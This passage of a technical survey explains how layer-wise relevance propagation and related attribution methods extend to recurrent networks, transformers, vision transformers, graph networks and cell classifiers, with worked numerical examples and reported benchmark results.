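where $\operatorname{cov}(x)$ is the table of variances and covariances of the inputs. If the signal and the noise both have a variance of 1, this table has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the weights are (1, −1), and the pattern is (1, 0). PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by the pattern, so the suppressor receives nothing. In deep networks the remedy has a cost: Sixt and colleagues found that heatmaps from both methods also converge to a fixed pattern, though more slowly for PatternAttribution.

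### Climate data and a chaotic system

Earth scientists mostly predict quantities, such as temperature, rather than classes. Antonios Mamalakis and colleagues published a synthetic benchmark for this case in 2022. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, the target in their data is a sum of functions, one for each input, so each input's true contribution is known, as in the additive classifiers from before LRP. The benchmark showed that sensitivity and contribution are different quantities, and that the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ loses the distinction between supporting and opposing inputs.

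Interactions between inputs make attribution difficult, and a sum of separate functions has none. The 2026 study therefore used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from a simplified model of convection whose solutions are chaotic. A ReLU network with three hidden layers learned to forecast the three variables a short time ahead almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9999$). Because the equations are known, the researchers could compute the true derivatives of the forecast without the network. As the reference for LRP and gradient × input, they used each variable's value times the true derivative of the forecast with respect to that variable.

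One version of LRP used the ε-rule with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in every layer. Two others changed only the second-to-last layer, where one used the γ-rule and the other used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Scores from the first version and the γ-rule version had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input. For the version with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the correlation was 0.68, or 0.50 ignoring signs. The sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the references for methods compared with their own type of reference, excluding the version with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and 0.19 to 0.33 for methods compared with the wrong type.

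These numbers can't show that the ε-rule is the right way to divide a prediction. The reference for LRP is gradient × input computed from the equations, so any rule close to gradient × input will match it if the network has learned the correct derivatives. The researchers acknowledge that each reference is a ground truth only for the methods they made it for.

The explanations differed most from the physics in the stable regions of the system, where the forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong derivatives. An explanation that reports these derivatives correctly will score badly against the equations. This limitation applies to all tests of this kind, because a known answer describes the data or the physics and tests the explanation only to the extent that the network has learned the same thing.

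### Heatmaps changed on purpose

All these tests use inputs that nobody has tampered with. In 2019 Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to an image can give it almost any heatmap while the network's output stays nearly the same. LRP was among the methods they manipulated. Müller, one of LRP's developers, was again a co-author.

The procedure starts from an image $x$ and a target heatmap $h^{t}$, which can come from a completely different picture. It then searches for a nearby image $x'$ that makes the following sum small:

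$$\lVert h(x') - h^{t}\rVert^2 + c\,\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ is the heatmap, $f$ the network's output and $c$ a weight that sets how strictly the output must stay the same. Someone who knows the network and can choose its inputs could use this to make a classifier appear to rely on harmless features. Someone could also deceive by changing the model. Sixt and colleagues mention a biased classifier built so that two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, would not reveal its bias.

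Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the curvature of the network's function. The images with a given output form a surface, and where this surface is strongly curved, a small step along it can turn the gradient in a very different direction. A ReLU network bends sharply wherever a neuron switches on or off. In the two-input network, the plain rule's value for input 1 jumped from 4 to −2 at such a bend, as input 2 rose from 3.98 to 4.02. Each value correctly describes the slope on its side of the bend, so in this case the instability comes from the network as much as from the method.

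Their remedy is to compute the explanation with a smoother activation function, the softplus, in place of the ReLU:

$$g(t) = \frac{1}{b}\ln\bigl(1 + e^{bt}\bigr).$$

This is almost a ReLU for large $b$, while a small $b$ turns the bend into a gentle curve. With $b = 1$, gradient × input for input 1 in the example moves only from 1.03 to 1.00 over the same step. However, the explanation now describes a slightly different network. At the first of the two points, the smoothed network outputs 12.05 instead of the original's 9.97. A larger $b$ narrows this gap but leaves more of the curvature that makes manipulation possible.

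## Recurrent networks and transformers, 2016–2026

The 2015 rules divide a neuron's relevance among the terms of a sum. Recurrent networks and transformers, the main kinds of network for text, also multiply signals by each other and divide them by their overall size. Neither operation is a sum with one term per input, so the rules don't specify how to divide the relevance among the inputs.

Gradient × input, which equals the plain rule in ReLU networks, shows how far the total can drift. Suppose that multiplying every input of a function by a positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then fixes the sum of the scores:

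$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\,f(x).$$

If multiplying all of an operation's inputs by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^k$, the gradient × input scores add up to $k$ times the output. A weighted sum without a bias has $k = 1$, so its scores add up to the output. A product of two signals has $k = 2$. For 3 · 4 = 12, each factor gets a score of 12, for a total of 24. A function that divides its inputs by their overall size has $k = 0$, because doubling all the inputs doesn't change the output, so its scores add up to zero. Most of the rules that researchers have proposed for these operations make the scores add up to the output, either by treating part of the operation as a constant or by dividing the scores by 2.

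### Layers that rescale a neuron by its neighbours

The problem first came up in image classifiers. Some convolutional networks of the time contained local renormalisation layers, which reduce a neuron's activation when its neighbours are strongly active:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\bigl(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\bigr)^c}.$$

With $b = c = 1$ and activations of 2 and 1, the first neuron's output is 2/(1 + 4 + 1), about 0.33. Gradient × input assigns −0.11 to each activation, even though the output is positive and the first activation is its only source.

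In 2016 Alexander Binder and other inventors of LRP proposed a rule for these layers based on a Taylor expansion. A suitable expansion compares the neuron's output with what it would be if its neighbours' activations were zero. In the example, the neuron's own activation would alone produce 2/5 = 0.4, and the linear term for the neighbour is −0.11, for a total of 0.29, close to the true 0.33. Dividing the relevance in these proportions assigns about 138 percent to the neuron's own activation and −38 percent to the neighbour, because the neighbour reduced the output.

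### Gates in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), gates control this memory. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its own previous state. One entry of the memory changes as follows:

$$c_t = g^{\text{keep}}_t\, c_{t-1} + g^{\text{in}}_t\, s_t,$$

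where $c_{t-1}$ is the old memory and $s_t$ is the new signal.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues dealt with these products in their 2017 study of sentiment analysis. Their rule gives all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Suppose the old memory is 4 and the network keeps half of it, while the new signal is −1 and its gate is 0.8. The new memory is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If its relevance is also 1.2, the plain rule assigns 2 to the old memory and −0.8 to the new signal. No relevance is lost, because the product has $k = 1$ when the gate is treated as a constant.

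The argument for this rule is that the signal carries the content and its sign, while a gate, which is never negative, only sets how much gets through. But a word can influence the prediction by opening or closing a gate. If the current word caused the network to keep only half of the old memory, it lowered the new memory by 2. It receives no relevance for this, though it can still receive relevance through its own signal. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* also considers a half-rule, which divides the relevance equally between gate and signal. The same choice came up again with transformers.

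### Attention and layer normalisation

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector. Its characteristic operation is attention, in which every token collects information from the others. The network computes three vectors from each token by ordinary weighted sums. The query describes what the token is looking for, the key describes what it has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ as the length of a key, attention takes three steps:

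$$Z = \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV.$$

The logit $Z_{ji}$ measures how well token $j$'s query matches token $i$'s key. The softmax turns each row of logits into positive attention weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

In a small example, one query attends to two tokens with logits of 1.1 and 0, which give attention weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5. Gradient × input assigns the values scores of 3 and 2, which already add up to the output. But the output also depends on the logits, whose scores total about −0.83. Because each logit is a product of the query and a key, the query and the keys each receive this amount, and the total falls to about 3.35.

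Layer normalisation causes a larger loss. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector from every entry and divides by the standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(x) + \epsilon}}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny, so doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged and $k$ is 0. For example, the vector (0, 6, 6, 8) has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so layer normalisation turns its last entry into 1. Gradient × input assigns the four entries contributions of 0, −0.67, −0.67 and 1.33 to this output, which add up to zero instead of 1. Since transformers apply layer normalisation many times, gradient × input cannot decompose their predictions.

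### Holding the attention weights constant

Ameen Ali and colleagues, among them LRP's co-inventors Montavon and Müller, proposed a remedy in 2022 that later papers call CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It treats both the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants. Attention then becomes a weighted sum of the values, and the plain rule applies:

$$R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{A_{ji}} = 0,$$

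where $p$ numbers the entries of a value vector. For layer normalisation of a vector with $N$ entries, the rule is

$$R_{x_i} = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - 1/N)}{x_j - \bar x}\,R_{y_j},$$

with $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the mean is a weighted sum, so it needs no special treatment. In the example, the relevance of 1 now divides into 0, −0.5, −0.5 and 2, and the sum is correct.

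These rules are easy to program. In a network without other complications, they give the same result as gradient × input with the weights and standard deviations held constant.

CP-LRP handles attention the way the 2017 rule handled gates, and it has the same limitation. A token that affects the prediction only by directing attention elsewhere gets no relevance for doing so. In a question about a picture, for example, the word "left" may matter mainly because it determines which image patches the network attends to.

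### Sending relevance through the softmax

Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, including LRP's co-inventors Lapuschkin and Samek, criticised CP-LRP for ignoring this route. Their 2024 method, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values:

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}.$$

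A Taylor expansion of the softmax then carries the relevance of the weights back to the logits:

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\Bigl(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\Bigr).$$

Since each logit is a product of a query and a key, the rule halves the logit's relevance again and divides one half among the query's entries and the other among the key's. All the denominators also contain a small $\varepsilon$. As in CP-LRP, relevance passes through the rescaling in layer normalisation unchanged.

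The two methods divide the output of 5 in the small attention example as follows:

| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Value of token 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logit of token 1 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Logit of token 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 2.09 |

The score is negative because token 1 has the lower value, so the attention it attracts pulls the average down. CP-LRP cannot show this. But more than half of the relevance is missing from AttnLRP's column, because the softmax turns logits of zero into equal weights, not zeros, which gives the Taylor expansion a constant term that belongs to no logit. If both tokens had the same value, all the relevance entering the softmax would disappear.

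AttnLRP's rules conserve relevance locally for products but not for the softmax, although You et al. describe them as conserving it. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that on image classifiers, CP-LRP's treatment of attention retained 82 percent of the relevance, while the softmax rule retained only 29 percent. Despite this loss, the softmax rule's heatmaps located objects better on ViT-B, a standard transformer for images.

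AttnLRP's inventors reported better results than CP-LRP in insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove features in order of their scores. They also applied the method to question answering, where a network must find the answer to a question in a text. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) reports that the token with the highest relevance was inside the answer in 94 percent of cases.

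### Three factors and two ways to group them

Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of every product makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. show this with $f = x_1x_2x_3$ and the inputs 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24. A network that computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to $x_1x_2$, which is then split into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. A network that computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives 12 to $x_1$ instead.

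| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

AttnLRP thus violates implementation invariance. If $x_1x_2$ is treated as an attention weight, CP-LRP holds it constant and assigns the full relevance of 24 to $x_3$. This result depends on which factor is called the value, so CP-LRP's answer is not neutral either.

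To see how much the order of multiplication matters in a trained network, You and colleagues removed the softmax from attention. The remaining product $QK^{\top}V$ can be computed as $(QK^{\top})V$ or $Q(K^{\top}V)$. They trained such networks on handwritten digits of 14 by 14 pixels to an accuracy of 85 percent, with the same weights in both versions. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with the leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores.

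In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two products, so they can't be regrouped. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that AttnLRP gives contradictory explanations of real language models, but it does show that splitting relevance into equal halves is a convention. A rule for the whole triple product could give each factor a third, or 8. You and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for attention, deriving one rule for a larger block of operations, much as LRP users merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring layer.

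### Agreement with leave-one-out scores on BERT

You and colleagues also compared the two methods on BERT, a 12-layer transformer for text that others had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They used two collections of reviews, SST, which has short texts, and IMDB, which has long ones. They masked one token at a time and calculated the correlation between the resulting leave-one-out scores and the relevances. They also ran perturbation tests, starting with either the least or the most relevant tokens. The gap in the table is the average output when the least relevant tokens are perturbed first minus the average output when the most relevant are, so a larger gap is better.

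| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out on the short texts and about equally well on the long ones. You et al. say that it does worse than AttnLRP in insertion and deletion tests, but their results show this only on SST, where the difference is just 0.04, and CP-LRP did better on IMDB.

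On SST, AttnLRP and CP-LRP also each did better in one half of the perturbation test. When the most relevant tokens were perturbed first, the average output was 0.05 with AttnLRP's ranking and 0.22 with CP-LRP's, so AttnLRP was better at finding the tokens that most affect the prediction. When the least relevant tokens were perturbed first, the averages were 0.88 and 1.00, so CP-LRP was better at finding the tokens that affect it least.

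A method can agree less with leave-one-out and still do better in the perturbation test, because leave-one-out itself does worse than LRP in that test. As the last row of the table shows, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores gives a smaller gap than either version of LRP, and on IMDB the gap is less than half as large. Leave-one-out gives low scores to tokens that can stand in for each other, as many words in a long review can, while the perturbation test also removes the others. Ancona and colleagues had found the same pattern in other networks. Leave-one-out and the perturbation test differed even more on IMDB, because the perturbation test removed 16 neighbouring tokens at a time.

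You and colleagues then mixed the two methods to find where the softmax rule does the most harm, starting with AttnLRP in every layer and switching some layers to CP-LRP. On SST, switching layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for CP-LRP in every layer. The softmax rule thus lowers this correlation mainly in the upper half of the network. Keeping the rule in only the first two layers gave a perturbation gap of 0.95, better than either pure method, so the 0.04 difference between the pure methods is weak evidence of which is more accurate.

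They offer two explanations for the errors. The first is that a softmax gives equal logits equal weights by default, so LRP spreads relevance evenly over inputs that provided no evidence. This doesn't quite fit the formula, which multiplies by the logit and so assigns no relevance to logits of zero. The second explanation is more convincing. The softmax rule is a linear approximation around the current logits, so it describes the effect of a small change in a logit but not the effect of removing a token. If two tokens both have logits of 10, each has a weight of 0.5, and removing one moves all the attention to the other.

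A later comparison also found no clear winner between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of perturbation gap on three transformers that classify cells by the activity of their genes. AttnLRP scored 1.28, 0.95 and 5.14, and CP-LRP's attention rule scored 1.20, 1.09 and 4.95. Gradient × input scored −0.60, −0.12 and 0.27, as expected, since its total collapses at every normalisation layer. Having a rule for attention and normalisation mattered much more than which of the two LRP rules was used.

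### Relevance for word positions

Attention alone does not account for word order, so many transformers add a position vector, which depends only on a token's place in the text, to the token's own vector. The plain rule can divide relevance between the two. If the token contributes 3 to an entry of the sum and the position contributes 1, and a neuron has a weight of 2 for that entry, the weighted activations are 6 and 2. The rule then splits a relevance of 8 into 6 for the token and 2 for the position. A heatmap that shows only the tokens' shares omits the position's share.

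In 2025 Yarden Bakish and colleagues argued that existing versions of LRP for transformers overlook the relevance of position and so violate conservation. They treat the input as pairs of a token and a position and give rules for several kinds of positional encoding. One of these, rotary encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the position, rather than adding anything to the token. Nishankar and colleagues treat this rotation as a linear map with fixed weights, which it is for any given position. Relevance then passes through without loss, but the position receives none of it, even though it helps determine where the attention goes.

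Cell2Sentence, one of the families of cell classifiers that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied, represents a cell as a list of gene names, with the most active gene first. Relevance was concentrated at the start of the list and declined steadily along it. Early genes may score higher because they are very active and typical of the cell type, or because the network gives more weight to early positions. The researchers acknowledge that their scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

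### Rules for operations instead of layers

Every new kind of layer has so far required new code. The AttnLRP software supports a short list of model families and needs a modified copy of the model for each. Lee and Millan Arias designed DynamicLRP to avoid this by defining rules for elementary operations, such as adding, multiplying or reshaping arrays of numbers. Software for training networks records these operations in a graph to compute gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward and applies one rule per operation.

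The graph does not always hold the numbers that LRP needs. For an addition $c = a + b$, both derivatives are 1, so the software doesn't need to store $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of $c$. When they are missing, DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$. It then divides the relevance and passes the shares along the route it has already searched. Lee and Millan Arias call the postponed calculation a promise.

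They wrote rules for 47 types of operation and checked them against the computation graphs of 15 models for images, text and sound. The models included Llama, the speech recogniser Whisper, and Mamba, which processes text without attention. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in these graphs, or 99.92 percent. The software can therefore run on nearly any current architecture, but this doesn't show that its scores are right, because an operation counts as covered even if its rule is poor.

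The rule they suggest for additions is a case in point. It divides relevance in proportion to absolute size:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\,R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|}\,R_c.$$

When a network adds $a = 6$ and $b = -4$, the absolute-value rule splits a relevance of 2 into 1.2 and 0.8, while the plain rule splits it into 6 and −4. Bach and colleagues gave the absolute-value rule as an example of a misleading decomposition. Such additions occur throughout a transformer, which adds the output of each block to the block's input.

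In perturbation tests DynamicLRP did as well as more specialised software. On a vision transformer its gap was 1.46, the same as AttnLRP's, while gradient × input scored about zero, no better than a random order. Lee and Millan Arias imitated AttnLRP's settings for this test and skipped the softmax, so the equal scores confirm that their software works but provide no evidence about the softmax rule. On the image classifier VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, against 1.69 for the LRP package Zennit. It processed 9.7 images per second, against 6.0 for the AttnLRP software, but needed 1.6 gigabytes of memory, against 0.96.

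They also repeated the question-answering test with two language models. The token with the highest relevance lay inside the answer the model chose in 97.5 percent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6 percent for Flan-T5-large. Only the Flan-T5-large run used AttnLRP's rules for attention, so the test hardly distinguishes between rules. The test is also easy, because a network that marks the start and end of an answer usually computes each token's score from that token's own vector in the top layer, and much of the relevance can pass straight down to the same token.

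### Vision transformers that reduce resolution

The original vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps the same number of tokens in every layer. Many later designs merge neighbouring patches, so the upper layers work on a coarser grid. Some restrict attention to small windows, and others replace the softmax with a calculation that takes less compute. AttnLRP has no rules for these steps. Nishankar and colleagues found that software without such rules falls back on the ordinary gradient, and that a single normalisation step handled this way is enough to reduce the total relevance to exactly zero.

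Their method, HiLRP, sorts every operation in these networks into four types:

- Linear maps use the ε-rule or the γ-rule.
- When two signals that both depend on the input are multiplied together, HiLRP treats one as a constant, as CP-LRP does.
- Normalisations and gates have a divisor or gate value that HiLRP also treats as a constant.
- Steps that only move numbers around, such as cutting the grid into windows, carry the relevance along with the numbers.

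Merging patches needs no rule of its own. The network joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one long vector, which is a rearrangement, and then applies a linear map, which is a weighted sum. If every step conserves relevance, any sequence of steps does too, and a new design built from the four types of step needs no new derivation. HiLRP stops with an error if it encounters a normalisation step that no rule covers.

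The researchers added up the pixel relevances of 100 images for each of five networks and divided the total by the class score. Perfect conservation would give a ratio of 1.

| Network | AttnLRP without additional rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

HiLRP avoids the collapse, but in four of the five networks most of the score still does not reach the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues call the results conservation-valid because relevance is conserved exactly between tokens and the loss occurs in the layers that turn pixels into tokens. They report that one sixth to four fifths of the score reaches the pixels, although their lowest result is 0.13. A user cannot read a pixel's relevance as a share of the prediction when the total is 0.13.

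The collapse is easy to miss because the heatmaps still look right. In the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, AttnLRP without additional rules succeeded on 80 to 98 percent of the images. A heatmap can pass this test even if its values cancel to zero, because it still has a highest point. The test is also lenient because most objects in the dataset are large and central. On two related measures of localisation, a fixed blob in the middle of the picture does better than most genuine methods. HiLRP scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on the five networks. On the original ViT-B it scored 0.70, below AttnLRP's 0.78 and well below the 0.93 of Grad-CAM, the method based on the last layer's activations.

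In a test that doesn't depend on the object's position, Nishankar and colleagues divided 50 images into segments and estimated each segment's Shapley value. The rank correlation of these values with HiLRP was 0.53 on a small Swin network and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2, compared with 0.52 and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. HiLRP therefore had a clear advantage only on EfficientViT-B2, whose form of attention doesn't give Grad-CAM a suitable map to work from. The results also depend on γ, which the researchers set to 0.25 for most layers. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine this value, although it affects every heatmap and, on EfficientViT-B2, the total relevance too.

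### Genes and their regulators

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked whether a transformer that classifies cells relied on marker genes, which are known to be characteristic of particular cell types. Ranking genes by relevance placed the markers higher than expected by chance, and much higher than ranking them by activity alone. In the hardest task, which distinguished 22 subtypes of blood cell, the relevance ranking matched the markers better when the prediction was correct than when it was wrong. This suggests that some of the errors come from relying on the wrong genes, though lists of known markers are incomplete and other genes may still be informative.

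They also built an artificial system of 128 genes in which they knew which gene regulates which. A transformer learned to predict how the activity of all the genes changes after an intervention on one of them. For each predicted gene, LRP measured how much relevance reached the part of the input that described the intervention. Genes with high scores were often direct targets of the altered gene, but the network's predicted changes identified the targets about equally well without any explanation method. After 5 of 20 training rounds, however, relevance already identified targets better than untrained networks did, while the predicted changes did not.

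Predictions also tended to be more accurate when a larger fraction of the relevance went to the intervention. The rank correlation between this fraction and accuracy was 0.90, and 0.67 after controlling for simple properties of the predicted changes. Removing the intervention from the input changed the outputs in a pattern that matched the relevances fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so the scores describe a real dependence of the network on this part of its input.

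In a further test, the researchers pretended to know the regulators of only the six most strongly affected genes. Relevance recovered these connections better than simple random controls did. But it did no better on the true system than on artificial ones in which each gene kept its number of connections but the connections were rearranged. It had picked out genes that react strongly to the intervention, without distinguishing direct targets from genes that react through others.

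### Hallucinations in models that see and hear

Some language models also accept images or sound, and they sometimes describe things that are not there. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) used AttnLRP to examine whether such hallucinations arise because the model relies too much on the text. They compared the total relevance of the image or sound tokens with that of the text tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, the image tokens received only 10 percent of the relevance. In Qwen2-Audio-7B, the sound tokens received 34 percent.

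They then used relevance to change the model's behaviour. Before the model produces each token, their method makes small adjustments to the keys and values in all layers, chosen to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P}\log\frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}} + \lambda\,D.$$

Here $P$ is the set of image or sound tokens, $k$ runs over all input tokens, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the largest relevances dominate. The first term falls as relevance moves from the text to the image or sound. $D$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the originals, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for this change. The model's weights stay the same, and the method discards the adjustments after each token.

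With this method, the image tokens' share rose to 17 percent and the sound tokens' share to 42 percent. Within an image, the share of relevance inside the box around the object in question also rose, from 27 to 35 percent after seven rounds of adjustment, although the method was not given the object's location. A version that was given the location reached 37 percent.

A rise in the quantity that a method maximises is not evidence that the model has become better at interpreting images. Allouche and Keshet argue that the adjustments can only move relevance between tokens, because LRP conserves total relevance. With AttnLRP, however, the total can change at every softmax, so the image's share may also rise because the text loses relevance at that step.

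The model's answers provide independent evidence that shifting relevance towards the image makes the model depend on it more. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 79.8 to 87.9 percent. The proportion of its descriptions that mentioned a non-existent object fell from 52 to 42.7 percent, but the proportion of the objects present that it mentioned also fell, from 75.2 to 72 percent. Two competing methods that adjust the model's internal signals without using relevance scores also raised accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, to 86.9 and 87.0 percent.

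## Scores for neurons, paths and components inside the network, 2016–2026

LRP's backward pass gives every neuron a relevance score on the way to the input, but a heatmap shows only the scores of the last layer the pass reaches. The intermediate scores require no extra computation. Since 2016, researchers have used them to draw coarser heatmaps, remove neurons the network doesn't need, and find the parts of a language model that produce a particular answer.

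### Splitting the score into paths

A path is a sequence of connected neurons, one per layer, from an input to the output. Its relevance is the output score multiplied by the fractions that the propagation rule hands on along the way:

$$R(i_0, i_1, \dots, i_L) = f(x)\,\prod_{l=1}^{L} p(i_{l-1}\,|\,i_l), \qquad p(i\,|\,j) = \frac{R_{i\leftarrow j}}{R_j}.$$

The two-input network has four paths. At the input (1, 2), under the plain rule, the path from input 1 through hidden neuron 1 has a relevance of 7 · (3/7) · 2 = 6. All four together look like this:

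| | Through hidden neuron 1 | Through hidden neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From input 1 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| From input 2 | −3 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 7 |

An input's relevance is the sum of the relevances of the paths that start there, and a hidden neuron's relevance is the sum over the paths that pass through it. No path contains two neurons of the same layer, so the relevance of a group of neurons within one layer is the sum of its members' relevances. Relevances can't be added this way across layers, because a path that contains several of the neurons would be counted more than once. For example, hidden neuron 1 and input 1 have relevances of 3 and 4, which sum to 7, but the three paths that contain at least one of them add up to 6 − 3 − 2 = 1.

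In the two-input network, each input has one path that supports the prediction and one that opposes it. The supporting paths add up to 12 and the opposing ones to −5. The input scores of 4 and 3 don't show this opposition, and neither do the hidden neurons' scores of 3 and 4. A network that computes $4x_1 + 1.5x_2$ directly would have the same input scores, even though both of its inputs only support the prediction.

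The path relevances therefore show how much of the score each route through the network carries for one prediction. They depend on the rule as much as the heatmap does. Under the positive-weights rule the four values are 3, 0, 0 and 4, and the opposition disappears. A real network also has far too many paths to read. Even a small digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons has about 25.7 million paths to each output, so in practice one has to choose which paths to add up.

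### Stopping at a chosen layer

The simplest choice is to stop the recursion early. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) introduced a cut-off layer below which the weights no longer influence the backward pass. Each neuron at the cut-off divides its relevance equally among all the pixels in its receptive field. The total relevance stays the same, but a higher cut-off produces a coarser heatmap.

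Equal division only makes sense where neurons receive different parts of the image. In the two-input network, both hidden neurons receive both inputs, so each input gets 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, whatever the weights are. Bach and colleagues warn that fully connected layers make the result meaningless.

They compared fine and coarse heatmaps on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, using a convolutional network and a Fisher vector classifier. Earlier heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier assigned relevance only to whole patches. To describe a patch, the classifier divides it into a 4 by 4 grid of cells, so passing relevance to the cells made the heatmap 16 times finer. In a picture of a dog in the snow, the finer heatmap showed that the Fisher vector classifier responded both to the dog's eyes and to dark pebbles that resembled eyes, while the network responded to a larger arrangement resembling a dog's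 face. Judging from a handful of pictures, the coarse heatmaps showed where each classifier found its evidence, and the fine ones gave a better idea of which edges and shapes it used.

### Walks through a graph

Paths matter more when the input is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer of a graph neural network, every node receives information from its neighbours and usually from itself. A path through the layers therefore corresponds to a walk through the graph, for example from one atom to its neighbour and back.

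Thomas Schnake and colleagues, including LRP's co-inventors Montavon and Müller, proposed scoring these walks instead of the nodes. Node scores don't show whether the prediction relied on information exchanged between nodes. Suppose a graph has two nodes, A and B, and the network has a single layer. If the walks A–A, A–B, B–A and B–B each have a relevance of 0.5, both nodes score 1. They also score 1 if A–A and B–B each have a relevance of 1 and the other two walks have none, but in that case no information exchanged between the nodes counted towards the prediction.

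The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. Xiong and colleagues describe a way to score a subgraph, such as a ring of atoms, without listing them. At each layer of the backward pass, their method sets the relevance of all nodes outside the subgraph to zero before continuing. The total relevance that reaches the input layer is then the sum over all walks that stay inside the subgraph. This usually differs from the sum of the scores of its individual nodes, which also includes walks that leave the subgraph.

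### Restricting the backward pass to chosen neurons

Concept relevance propagation, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, applies the same masking to image classifiers. The user picks a neuron or a whole channel (all the neurons that share a filter), sets the relevance of everything else in that layer to zero, and continues the backward pass to the pixels. In the two-input network, restricting the pass to hidden neuron 1 gives the inputs relevance scores of (6, −3), and restricting it to hidden neuron 2 gives (−2, 6). Each of these partial heatmaps has one positive and one negative score, but they add up to the ordinary heatmap, (4, 3), where both scores are positive.

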